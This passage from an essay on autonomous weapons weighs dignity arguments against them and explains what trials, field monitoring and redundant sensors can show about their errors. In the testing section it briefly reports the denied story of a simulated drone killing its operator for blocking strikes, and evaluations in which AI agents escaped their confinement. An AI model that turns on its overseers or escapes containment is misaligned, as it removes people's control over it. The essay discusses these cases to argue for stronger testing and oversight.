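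He supports the second step by pointing out that human rights bodies widely condemn laws that require a death sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria. If the death penalty is used at all, a judge must consider the particular case. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court also struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because of the dignity of those on board. In both cases, lawmakers had decided in advance that a category of people could be killed.

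But enemy soldiers are neither in custody like the convict nor innocent like the passengers. As Heyns acknowledges, the law of war lets commanders attack people by category, without showing that each one is an immediate threat. A general who orders an attack on a regiment therefore makes roughly the kind of decision to kill by category that the legislature may not make.

Heyns also does not require someone to deliberate before every shot. He would probably accept a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a human has identified, provided it strikes soon after launch. He allows that programming a weapon may give people enough control, if they can override it and have time to do so. This makes his view practical, but it makes the second step harder to defend, because when an officer approves a group of soldiers as targets, those soldiers get no individual consideration either.

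The philosopher Peter Asaro argues, as Sharkey explains, that the law of war is unlike the rules of chess because people have to interpret it. For example, Red Cross guidelines say that a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if his actions do enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Someone has to weigh the evidence, consider other ways of reading it and reach an informed opinion. Asaro thinks the law presupposes that a human being will do this, and that the authority to kill depends on it. Heyns adds that people have no power to use force without applying their minds, and cannot delegate a power they do not have. On this view, just as a bystander who correctly guesses that a defendant is guilty has not convicted him, a killing without human judgement is arbitrary even if the victim was a lawful target.

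The point about interpretation is strong when a civilian may have joined the fighting but weak when the target is a submarine. It also doesn't explain why a machine that interpreted the rules as well as a lawyer would lack authority. Heyns answers that people would not accept a computer's verdicts as justice even if lawyers could not tell them from a judge's. This is a claim about present attitudes, which may change, but it fits the idea that a court's authority depends on who is accountable for the verdict as well as on whether it is correct. Asaro mentions dignity, and his argument is closest to the recognition meaning, but he objects more to the lack of legitimate authority than to the lack of respect.

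The philosopher Robert Sparrow centers his argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016) on recognizing the enemy as a person. He builds on Thomas Nagel's view that fighting must remain a relation between persons, in which attackers respond to something about the people they attack. A rifleman who shoots at a man for fighting him at least treats the man as an opponent. A robot cannot take any attitude towards a person, so if the robot is what kills, the relation is missing and the killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

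Sparrow accepts that much depends on that "if". If the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, the commander may still stand in the right relation to the victim. The argument then depends on what people think respect requires, which is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to justify a prohibition. Conventions about respect can bind armies, which may not mutilate the enemy's dead even though the dead feel nothing.

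### Reducing people to data

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also objects to the way these weapons recognise people. Human Rights Watch campaigns on the issue and co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 groups. The report starts from the premise that every person has dignity, and argues that a killing respects it only if whoever kills takes the victim's worth into account. Whether a weapon respects dignity therefore depends on how it comes to attack someone as well as on whom it hits.

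An autonomous weapon that attacks people has to find them by measurable signs, such as weight, heat or sound. Its developers choose those signs, or train software to find them, long before anyone is in danger. When the weapon is used, it compares sensor readings with the pattern. No one considers the individual at either stage, which Human Rights Watch calls "digital dehumanization". Suppose a weapon guarding a post attacks any upright, warm shape carrying something long. It might kill a farmer with a hoe by mistake. Human Rights Watch would say that this violated his dignity, and that killing a soldier with a rifle would violate the soldier's too, even though the weapon had worked correctly. The organisation says its objection would stand even if such weapons made no errors.

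The objection depends on whether anyone thinks about the person the data describe. Using data about people can't be the whole problem, because doctors treat patients on the basis of blood tests, and a sniper with a thermal sight also sees a warm shape. The objection therefore also applies to a human officer who approves a name from a target list after a glance at some phone records.

Automated weapons that target tanks are a hard case for the dignity objection. Their software classifies the vehicle and has no data about the crew inside, yet these weapons usually cause less outrage than weapons that target people. If ignoring people is no more respectful than classifying them, then either the dignity objection also applies to weapons that target tanks, or the outrage has another source, such as the fear that a weapon targeting people will often pick civilians.

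### The same death, chosen differently

Suppose a missile kills a sentry at his post. In one version, an officer watched him for a minute and decided to fire. In the other, software selected him after the weapon had lost contact with its operators. The missile and the wound are the same, and nobody humiliated him in either version, so the two killings differ only in whether someone recognized him as a person before he was killed.

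Some people object that this cannot matter to the sentry, who is dead either way. Heyns replies that how a life ends affects its meaning, and that knowing a machine might choose you affects your dignity while you are alive. His second point does not apply to a sentry who had never heard of such weapons. A better reply is that people can wrong someone who never finds out, for instance by spreading lies about him after his death.

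But the officer might approve every target on his screen without considering any of them. A human would then have made the decision, yet the sentry would have received no more recognition than he would have from the software. If the objection is sound, it applies to this case too. It therefore supports having a person who pays attention, which a rule requiring human approval does not guarantee.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks that soldiers should be able to show mercy but doubts that autonomous weapons violate dignity. He compares them with a mortar fired at an enemy position, which may kill several soldiers or none. Nobody can say why a particular man died, except that he was a soldier in the wrong place. Similarly, an autonomous weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers might pick one of three for reasons nobody can trace. In both cases, a person decided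 to kill enemy soldiers without choosing which ones. Leveringhaus sees no reason why the weapon's selection should violate the victim's dignity if the mortar shell does not.

Critics of automated weapons have a stronger case if they blame the person who left the choice to the machine than if they accuse the machine of failing to respect the person it kills, because they also say that machines are incapable of respect. Similarly, if a judge sentenced prisoners by spinning a wheel, the judge would wrong them, not the wheel. But the judge would wrong them because judges have a duty to consider each prisoner and the time to do it, whereas a mortar crew has no such duty to each man in a trench.

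The comparison with the mortar therefore depends on whether soldiers owe an enemy individual consideration when they can give it. In his report to the United Nations, Heyns suggests that they do, since he objects to losing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". On this view, firing a shell at a trench nobody can see into is easier to justify than letting a drone decide whether to kill a man it has circled above for ten minutes with a working video link.

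A landmine's victim receives no recognition, and Heyns told the United Nations that the lack of a human decision was among the reasons for banning landmines. That makes his position consistent, but mines are poor evidence for it because they also kill farmers and children long after a war. A better test of the dignity objection would be a mine inside a fenced and guarded missile base that only attacking soldiers could reach and that switched itself off after a day. Anyone who objects much less to this mine was mostly worried about civilians. In 2017 Heyns also gave a reason for banning mines that is unrelated to dignity, writing that someone could conceivably use them lawfully in a particular case but that the risk of abuse is too high.

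A soldier who hates his enemy and taunts him before killing him recognises him as a person and uses that to degrade him. A machine has no wish to humiliate anyone, so if dignity means freedom from degrading treatment, being killed by the machine is less bad.

Heyns and Human Rights Watch reply that people can respect others, though some do not, while machines never can. But a victim is no better off because a different soldier might have been decent. A more convincing reply is that indifference can be insulting too. The report to the United Nations mentions a comparison with exterminating vermin, which people can do without hatred. The insult would again come from the people who sent the machine. Even so, the dignity argument shows at most that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a soldier who takes killing seriously.

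### Whose dignity, and compared with what?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects that people use "dignity" for almost anything they find immoral. According to Sharkey, he limits it to a few basic rights of individuals, including the rights not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. When he asks whose rights autonomous weapons would violate, he sets soldiers aside because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians usually cannot leave, but he does not think an autonomous weapon humiliates them simply by killing them.

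He does think the weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread. The machines would belong to only one side, nobody could predict them, and they might not be able to tell civilians from fighters. The resulting mental suffering could be severe enough to violate dignity, as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause such dread too, so this objection is not specific to autonomous weapons.

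Birnbacher dismisses the case of soldiers too quickly, since conscripts often cannot opt out. Accepting that one may die in war also does not mean accepting every way of being killed or injured. International law bans blinding lasers, for example, partly to protect soldiers. Leveringhaus agrees that such limits exist, but they concern cruel effects, and a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it. Birnbacher also finds no violation of a right to recognition because his list does not include that right, and Heyns and Sparrow would say that the list is incomplete.

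Ariadna Pop, whose criticisms Sharkey also describes, considers two ways of basing the objection on status. In the version derived from Kant, people have dignity because they can make their own choices. Autonomous weapons interfere with this, but so does any other force that harms people. In the other version, dignity is a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone, so being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. Pop notes that the weapons' opponents don't argue this. It would be a weak argument, because when an emperor throws a man to a lion, the insult comes from the emperor rather than the lion. This again puts the wrong in the decision to use the machine.

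Existing weapons raise a harder problem, since many of them kill people whom nobody sees. Leveringhaus doubts that NATO pilots bombing from 15,000 feet in the Kosovo war were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He concludes that either all such impersonal killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

That choice may be too stark, because recognition can come in degrees. A pilot sees much less than an infantryman but still knows he is about to kill people and has to decide whether to release the bomb. Leveringhaus makes a similar point for a different purpose, arguing that autonomous weapons are objectionable because they remove the last chance for a person to refuse. Someone who regrets how impersonal war has become can consistently object to making it more so. But an objection based on degree is weaker than one based on a clear line, and anyone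 who makes it has to explain why this further step deserves a ban when high-altitude bombing did not.

Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons offend dignity, but that the concept is too disputed to justify a ban on its own. People on both sides of the debates over abortion and euthanasia appeal to it. She also cites the president of the South Korean university KAIST, who responded to a threatened boycott by promising to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". His promise clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is unclear what else it covers. He might have meant all military research, all research in which AI replaces human control, or something narrower.

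Chengeta notes in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* that scholars have criticized the idea of humanity for the same vagueness, but he discusses how it has still influenced human rights, humanitarian and criminal law. He also draws on ubuntu, the African idea that people are who they are through others, which conflicts with Birnbacher's view that dignity belongs only to individuals.

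Chengeta's examples suggest that lawyers can use a concept without agreeing on its definition. Courts can apply a ban on degrading treatment because almost everyone agrees on the central cases. Killing a lawful target selected by a machine is not a central case, and Sharkey's criticism is strongest there. She still supports banning such weapons, mainly because she thinks machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack is proportionate.

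### If the machine kills fewer people wrongly

Suppose soldiers would lawfully kill 1,000 enemy fighters in a war and wrongly kill 100 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill the same fighters but only 40 civilians. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that any weapon performs like this. In this example, refusing to use the weapons would result in 60 more civilian deaths.

Heyns would still refuse. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even when it could save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it could stop terrorists. The comparison with torture is weaker than it looks, because torture inflicts terrible suffering that the victim would otherwise escape, whereas the 1,000 fighters die either way and a ban would change only who or what selected them. The 60 civilians also have rights to life and dignity.

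Heyns also predicts that people will make less effort to prevent wars if machines do the killing. If he is right, the weapons might not save lives overall. But this is a prediction about consequences, so strong enough evidence to the contrary could refute it.

His best answer is that armies can often have both accuracy and human control, and may have a duty to use weapons that offer both if they are available. Software could check every target and block the shot if it detected signs of a civilian, and a person would decide on the rest. If this reduced wrongful deaths to 45, insisting on a human decision would result in five additional deaths instead of 60. But this arrangement does not help when the enemy is jamming the radio link or an attack is too fast for anyone to assess.

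Asaro would have to say that accuracy does not give a machine the authority to kill. Similarly, few of us would replace fair trials with a secret program that made fewer mistakes, even though courts acquit some guilty people who go on to kill. On this view, we should accept the 60 deaths so that humans keep making the decisions about killing. That position is coherent, but its defenders should openly say that they accept those deaths, and it becomes harder to defend as the number grows.

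If Sparrow is right that the robot itself does the killing, making it more accurate does not create the missing relation between killer and victim, and he has to accept the 60 deaths too. If his argument depends on convention, the answer could change over time, because people who had seen soldiers kill their neighbours by mistake might come to think it more disrespectful to choose the less accurate weapon.

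Human Rights Watch has the least room to compromise. It says the objection would stand even if the weapons made no errors, so it would have to reject them even if they killed no civilians. It also thinks that outcome is extremely unlikely, which is a reasonable doubt but doesn't settle whether rejecting the weapons would be right if it happened.

Accuracy matters more to the critics of the dignity argument. Birnbacher thinks better targeting would remove one source of civilians' dread, though the weapons might still be unpredictable and belong to only one side. With more accurate weapons, Sharkey would lose what she considers the best reason for a ban and have to rely on others, such as the risk that these weapons make war more likely. Leveringhaus notes that if the weapons did violate dignity, moral theories that do not judge acts by their results alone would forbid trading dignity for lives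 saved. His own objection is that no person can refuse to kill at the last moment, and he allows that lives saved could outweigh it. He says the gain would have to be high and that defenders of the weapons must prove it, but he does not say how many lives would be enough.

Whether greater accuracy could answer the dignity objection also depends on whose complaint it is. A civilian whose risk of wrongful death falls by 60% has good reason to prefer the machine, and it would be odd to defend her dignity with a rule she rejects and that makes her more likely to die. An enemy fighter gains nothing from the improvement, so it gives him no reason to waive a claim to human consideration, if he has one. If the objection rests on a duty of those who kill, as Asaro's does, rather than on a right of the victims, even the civilian cannot waive that duty.

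Better accuracy therefore can't refute the claim that people deserve recognition from whoever decides to kill them, though it does mean that acting on that claim leads to more deaths. The victim may never notice the lack of recognition, and artillery crews commit the same wrong, if it is one, so avoiding it seems too slight a reason to accept 60 deaths. It is a much better reason to keep an attentive person in the decision when doing so leads to few extra deaths or none.

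## Rigorous testing: what trials can and cannot show

Trials can help assess the risks that a weapon will err in ways nobody foresaw and that every copy will make the same errors, but they cannot settle whether a machine should choose who dies. Testing is the most direct response to opacity, because people who cannot tell why a neural network produces a given output can still observe what it does. They can repeat the test thousands of times if they have the money, though even that many trials prove less than one might expect.

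### Kinds of test

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that such a system does its job where people will use it. A weapon can pass one and fail the other. The Patriot software seems to have applied its overly broad criteria correctly to the Tornado, so only validation could have caught the problem.

Engineers do developmental testing while they build a weapon, often on one part at a time and under controlled conditions, so they can fix faults. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the complete weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. An image-recognition system that identifies vehicles correctly on a workbench may do badly when the lens is dusty and the crew is tired.

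Test results alone do not determine whether a weapon enters service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against set criteria. The decision to field a weapon also depends on military need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. An army can therefore field a weapon that tested badly without anyone having hidden the results.

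A trial result holds only for the conditions tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under them. "The recogniser is 99% accurate" includes none of these. A usable claim would be that in daylight, from below 500 metres and without camouflage, the recogniser mistook civilian lorries for military ones in fewer than 1% of trials. Anyone planning a night attack can see that this claim does not cover it.

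### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off the attack or ask an operator for input. The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence", but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

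Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, but not from testing. The exempt weapons include those that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects rather than people. A Patriot guarding a base in automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after they were mistaken for missiles.

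The Pentagon's independent test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees standards for realistic trials, approves operational test plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant work that went beyond what the law requires and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office's duties under the 2023 directive have not changed. The armed services run most of the trials, and the cuts won't necessarily make those worse, but they leave fewer people outside the services to question a test plan or dispute a generous reading of the results.

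The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the directive to be revised within 90 days, by September 3, and according to CSIS it also requires annual reviews after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and there seems to have been no public report since then of a finished revision. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force, unless the department has replaced it without announcing the change.

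A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that a rushed revision would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire, and asked how the department would prevent it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials without a single false engagement. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is:

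chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A weapon that fails often would rarely get through many trials without a failure. Statisticians commonly reject a failure rate if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, and they call this 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot reject is therefore the one at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and:

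upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a weapon's failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would carry out an average of 10 false engagements in every 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to reliably distinguish a perfect weapon from one that attacks wrongly once in every thousand engagements.

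A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The engineers would want to fix the fault and carry on, but the fix changes the software, so strictly speaking they would have to restart the count from zero.

The number of trials grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
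| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 411 years |

No army will test a weapon for 41 years, so trials alone cannot exclude very rare failures. Such failures matter more when a weapon has many chances to fail. In 2003, the Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights. At that rate, testers who flew 3,000 aircraft past a battery would have had about a 14% chance of seeing at least one shootdown.

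The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames from 30 flights are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, because the frames from each flight share the same light, terrain and vehicles. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

Other kinds of evidence can be stronger than trials. If a drone carries only enough fuel for 20 minutes, we know without 3 million test flights that it cannot attack anything an hour's flight away. Physical limits like this cap the harm from errors that the trials missed, although they do not make a recogniser more accurate.

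### What changes between the trials and the war

The bound applies to a battle only if the battle resembles the trials. Suppose just 60 of the 3,000 failure-free trials took place in smoke. If the fighting takes place in smoke, only those 60 count, and they allow a failure rate of up to 5%, so the overall figure of 0.1%, though correct, would be of no use to the commander.

An enemy can also change the conditions by looking for the rare pattern that fools a recogniser and then using it every time. The directive tells testers to allow for an adaptive adversary. They can play the adversary themselves, but they will try only the tricks they think of. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, concludes that testing military systems is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine those systems.

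The software also changes often. Pan and colleagues say that engineers should document every change to a model or its tools and retest whatever the change affects, because earlier test results may no longer apply. In a neural network, it is hard to tell what a change affects because retraining alters weights that all the labels share. Frequent updates also leave fewer trials for each version. A team that can run 3,000 trials a year and updates its software every month has 250 trials for each version, enough to rule out only failure rates above 1.2%.

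More of these updates will contain AI-written code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, that requires developers to treat such code as unverified and a human to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Human review will catch some mistakes before a trial does, but it does not add any trials to the new version's record.

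### Simulation, attacks by testers and monitoring in the field

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. Browne and Bailey think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties before anyone can have statistical confidence in it. A computer that runs one engagement a second would finish 3 million in about 35 days, instead of four centuries. But 3 million runs without a failure establish a failure rate only for the simulated world. If nobody modeled how a wet road reflects the heat of an engine, the weapon will not encounter that reflection until it is in use.

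Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that testing self-driving cars on real roads was essential for finding latent failure modes, faults that appear only in particular circumstances. She thinks relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She recommends physical test ranges for AI and common test protocols, and she prefers strict testing and governance to an outright ban.

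The comparison with cars probably makes weapons look better tested than they are. A fleet of cars meets real traffic every day, and hardly anyone on the road is trying to make the cars crash. Most weapons are rarely fired in peacetime, and then only at targets their own side has set up. Carmakers can also calculate a failure rate by dividing failures by miles driven. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports with no record of how much the systems were used can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

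Testers can also try to make a weapon fail, for example by jamming its radio, setting out decoys, or sending a friendly aircraft past it with its IFF switched off. An afternoon of this may expose a fault that random trials would take years to find, because most random trials are easy cases. It is hard to estimate a failure rate from the results, though. If a weapon fails five of 50 trials that experts designed to defeat it, nobody can infer that it will fail 10% of the time in battle. A weapon that passes all 50 may still have faults that the experts didn't think to test for.

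Hawley says that specialists like him are very good at predicting which kinds of error people will make when operating automated systems, but very weak at predicting when or how many. Knowing the kind of error is often useful to a commander, because he then knows which conditions to avoid.

Only monitoring in the field shows how a weapon performs against the real enemy on the real terrain. The directive requires it, so that officials can see when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests. In practice, monitoring is patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which include tools for identifying targets. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously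 monitor their project after deployment, which is not a good sign, although some of the projects were at an early stage and 10 answers are too few to describe all 300.

Even careful monitoring finds a fault only after the weapon has gone wrong, and perhaps after someone has died. It can also miss the worst errors. If a drone blows itself up along with a farmer's truck, and nobody inspects the site, the army may record a successful strike on an enemy vehicle and count it in the weapon's performance figures.

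### When tests do find the fault

Testers can find a dangerous fault and still not prevent the accident. Hawley writes that the Patriot's operational tests before 2003 had produced some of the same kinds of incident that later killed three airmen, and that the Army did not act on them. A shootdown would have been unlikely in 3,000 routine flights, so these tests revealed more than expected from those odds. Tests that put crews in awkward situations are far more useful than the same number of routine flights.

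Part of the trouble was that the Pentagon, according to Hawley, leaves most serious evaluation to formal tests near the end of development, when there is rarely time or money to redesign a weapon or test it again. After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that such incidents still happened in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from the script and the crew met something they had not trained for. This is one insider's account, and he doesn't say how many incidents there were, but it suggests that scripted tests make a weapon look safer than it is.

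In July 2025, two US Navy drone boats, one built by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies, collided off California. According to TRT World, one boat had stalled, and officials were still trying to fix a software problem when the other struck it. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If that is right, testing each boat or program separately could easily have missed the problem.

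The Pentagon described such trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", much as Anduril defended the exercise in which its boats stopped. But the organisers had designed this trial to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. A demonstration is a poor substitute for a test because its organisers have an incentive to choose conditions in which the boats will work. Afterwards the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

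Wood worries that makers may hide faults if failed tests cause scandals. In 2023 newspapers around the world reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because he kept preventing it from destroying its targets. The Air Force said that no such simulation had taken place, and the colonel who had told the story called it a thought experiment. Wood argues that even if it had happened, a test that exposed such behaviour would have served its purpose. He suggests that if the maker of the F-22 had known of the date-line fault and feared a scandal, it could have kept the jets away from the date line until they had to cross it in a war.

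He is right that punishing every failure encourages people to hide failures, but the Patriot's testers did not hide theirs, and the fault still reached the battlefield. Openness helps only if someone with the power to delay the weapon has to respond to the test report. An office that neither builds the weapon nor needs it soon is better placed than the programme's managers to insist on a response.

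### Agents that change as they work

All these methods work less well on AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

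Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices to see whether methods like these can support such a promise. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, including that testers can set bounds on what a system might do, that it will behave similarly when they run it again, and that evidence from earlier tests still applies. They conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

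Agents are hard to test partly because they work through long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A real agent may correct an early mistake or build a whole plan on it, so testers have to judge complete sequences of actions. An agent that retains information from earlier work is also no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. And two agents can each produce a sensible plan that conflicts with the other's, which tests of either agent alone would not show.

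Richard and colleagues think the documented methods for testing agents cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but could support narrower claims as the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent stays within a limited mission, that software outside it blocks forbidden actions, or that its answers vary only within a set limit from run to run. Some evidence can come only from use, so officials would have to keep renewing the decision to field the system. An approval might expire after six months or whenever the model changes, and a named person would be responsible for what remained unknown.

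The study reviews test methods but does not test any agents. It therefore shows gaps in the case for trusting agents, but does not show that they fail often. It also does not examine how well human supervisors would catch an agent's mistakes, which matters a great deal for a system that only proposes options.

Testing agents can be dangerous. Pan and colleagues cite evaluations of hacking ability, run with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, in which agents got out of their supposed confinement and affected real systems. Testers of an armed system would need barriers that do not depend on the agent's software, such as dummy warheads or an empty stretch of sea.

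### When waiting costs lives

Five months of trials is a long time for soldiers under attack by enemy drones. If a new weapon would protect them, each month of testing means deaths the weapon could have prevented, and an enemy that tests less may field its weapons first.

Hegseth put this argument into policy in a memo of September 28, 2026, on counter-drone weapons, only some of which are autonomous. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must sign an explanation if they refuse a request, and are to grant interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the services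 will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The principle is sound, because delay does have victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anti-drone gun would save five lives a month, so three more months of trials would mean 15 more deaths. If the trials had a 10% chance of uncovering a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people, they would save four lives on average, and the army should field the gun now. If the fault could kill 400, because every gun at every base shares it and airliners fly nearby, the trials would save 40 lives on average, and the army should wait. The objection is strongest for a weapon that can do little damage and protects people in immediate danger, and much weaker for a drone that will search a wide area for targets for hours.

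An official who grants interim approval still has to know what "low risk" means. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. That may be acceptable if a crew approves each shot and can see the target, but it is much harder to accept if the gun fires on its own near an airport. Avoiding duplicate reviews saves time and does little harm when nothing has changed. But the enemy may change his drones or tactics while the gun stays the same, and someone has to treat that as a material change too.

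Rushing weapons into service can also lose the military advantage it is meant to gain. Gallego points out that an accident that killed an ally's soldiers or civilians could lead that ally to restrict American bases or overflight. An adversary who knew the weapons had not been fully tested would have a reason to provoke such an accident.

Armies can reduce some of the delay by organising testing differently, without running fewer trials. Hegseth started Project Agincourt on September 30, 2026, as a step towards a command for autonomous warfare. It is supposed to bring operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasise rapid testing and fielding. Earlier contact with operators would address Hawley's complaint that tests come too late to change anything. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as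 responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. The people who judge whether a weapon is ready would then belong to the organisation waiting to use it.

An army that needs a weapon quickly can also limit its use to the conditions already tested. If it has tested an anti-drone gun only by day, over open ground and away from air routes, it can soon field the gun in those conditions and keep testing it for others. Soldiers at those posts get protection early, but those defending a town at night have to wait.

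## Redundant information: independent evidence before firing

Even in the conditions its testers tried, an automated gun will sometimes mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat. An army can guard against this by requiring redundant information, which is evidence about the same target from more than one source, before the gun fires. The more independently the sources err, the more this helps. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when sources fail together because of a shared fault or triggering event.

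### Spare copies, extra sensors and different evidence

The simplest form of redundancy is a spare copy of a component, such as an identical computer that takes over if the first burns out. But a spare has the same design faults as the original. If the Patriot battery at Dhahran had kept a second computer running alongside the first, both clocks would have drifted by the same third of a second.

Designers can also connect several sensors to one algorithm. A drone might feed images from a daylight camera and an infrared camera to the same neural network. If mud covers one lens, the other camera still works. But a network that has learned to treat any lorry parked on sand as a missile launcher may make that mistake with images from either camera.

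Sources protect much better against a shared fault when they differ in physics, data and software. A radar times the echoes of its own pulses, an infrared sensor measures heat, and an IFF reply shows that an aircraft carries the right equipment and codes. Something that misleads one of them won't necessarily mislead the others. But they may still share a power supply, a clock, or the navigation signal used to place their sightings on a map.

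### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two sources each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks, and a weapon may fire only if both flag the same track. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of harmless tracks.

Now suppose that a tenth of each source's false alarms have a common cause, such as a wrong entry in a database of air routes that both use. That cause sets off both sources on 0.1% of harmless tracks. The other 0.9% of false alarms are still independent, so:

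joint false-alarm rate ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

The joint false alarm rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the rate with full independence. More than nine in ten of these false alarms come from the common cause, so reducing each source's other errors would hardly help. Adding ten more sources that use the same database would hardly help either, because the rate could never fall below 0.1%.

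Requiring two sources to agree also makes the weapon miss more threats. If each source independently misses 5% of threats, both detect only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them, so the weapon misses 9.75%.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile.

| Rule for firing | Harmless tracks flagged (of 990) | Hostile tracks missed (of 10) | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
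|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 9.9 | 0.5 | 49% |
| Both of two, independent | 0.1 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Both of two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1.1 | 1.0 | 89% |
| Any two of three, independent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 97% |

A commander who applies the 90% threshold from the earlier examples and wrongly believes that the two sources are independent will put the chance that the target is hostile at 99% and fire. The true chance is 89%, just below the threshold.

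Requiring any two of three sources to agree reduces both false alarms and missed targets, but the army has to pay for a third sensor. A shared cause of error in all three would still push the number of false alarms back above one.

The value of requiring agreement also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile. With 10 hostile tracks and the shared cause, the two-source rule prevents about nine false engagements and lets through an average of about 0.5 more attackers. The rule is worth using in that case unless a missed attacker is about 19 times as bad as a false engagement. In a heavy raid, with 500 hostile tracks out of 1,000, it prevents four or five false engagements and lets through about 24 more attackers, so it is worth using only if a false engagement is more than five times as bad as a missed attacker. A ship under heavy attack therefore has a reason to fire on less evidence,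 even though its own aircraft may be returning through the same airspace.

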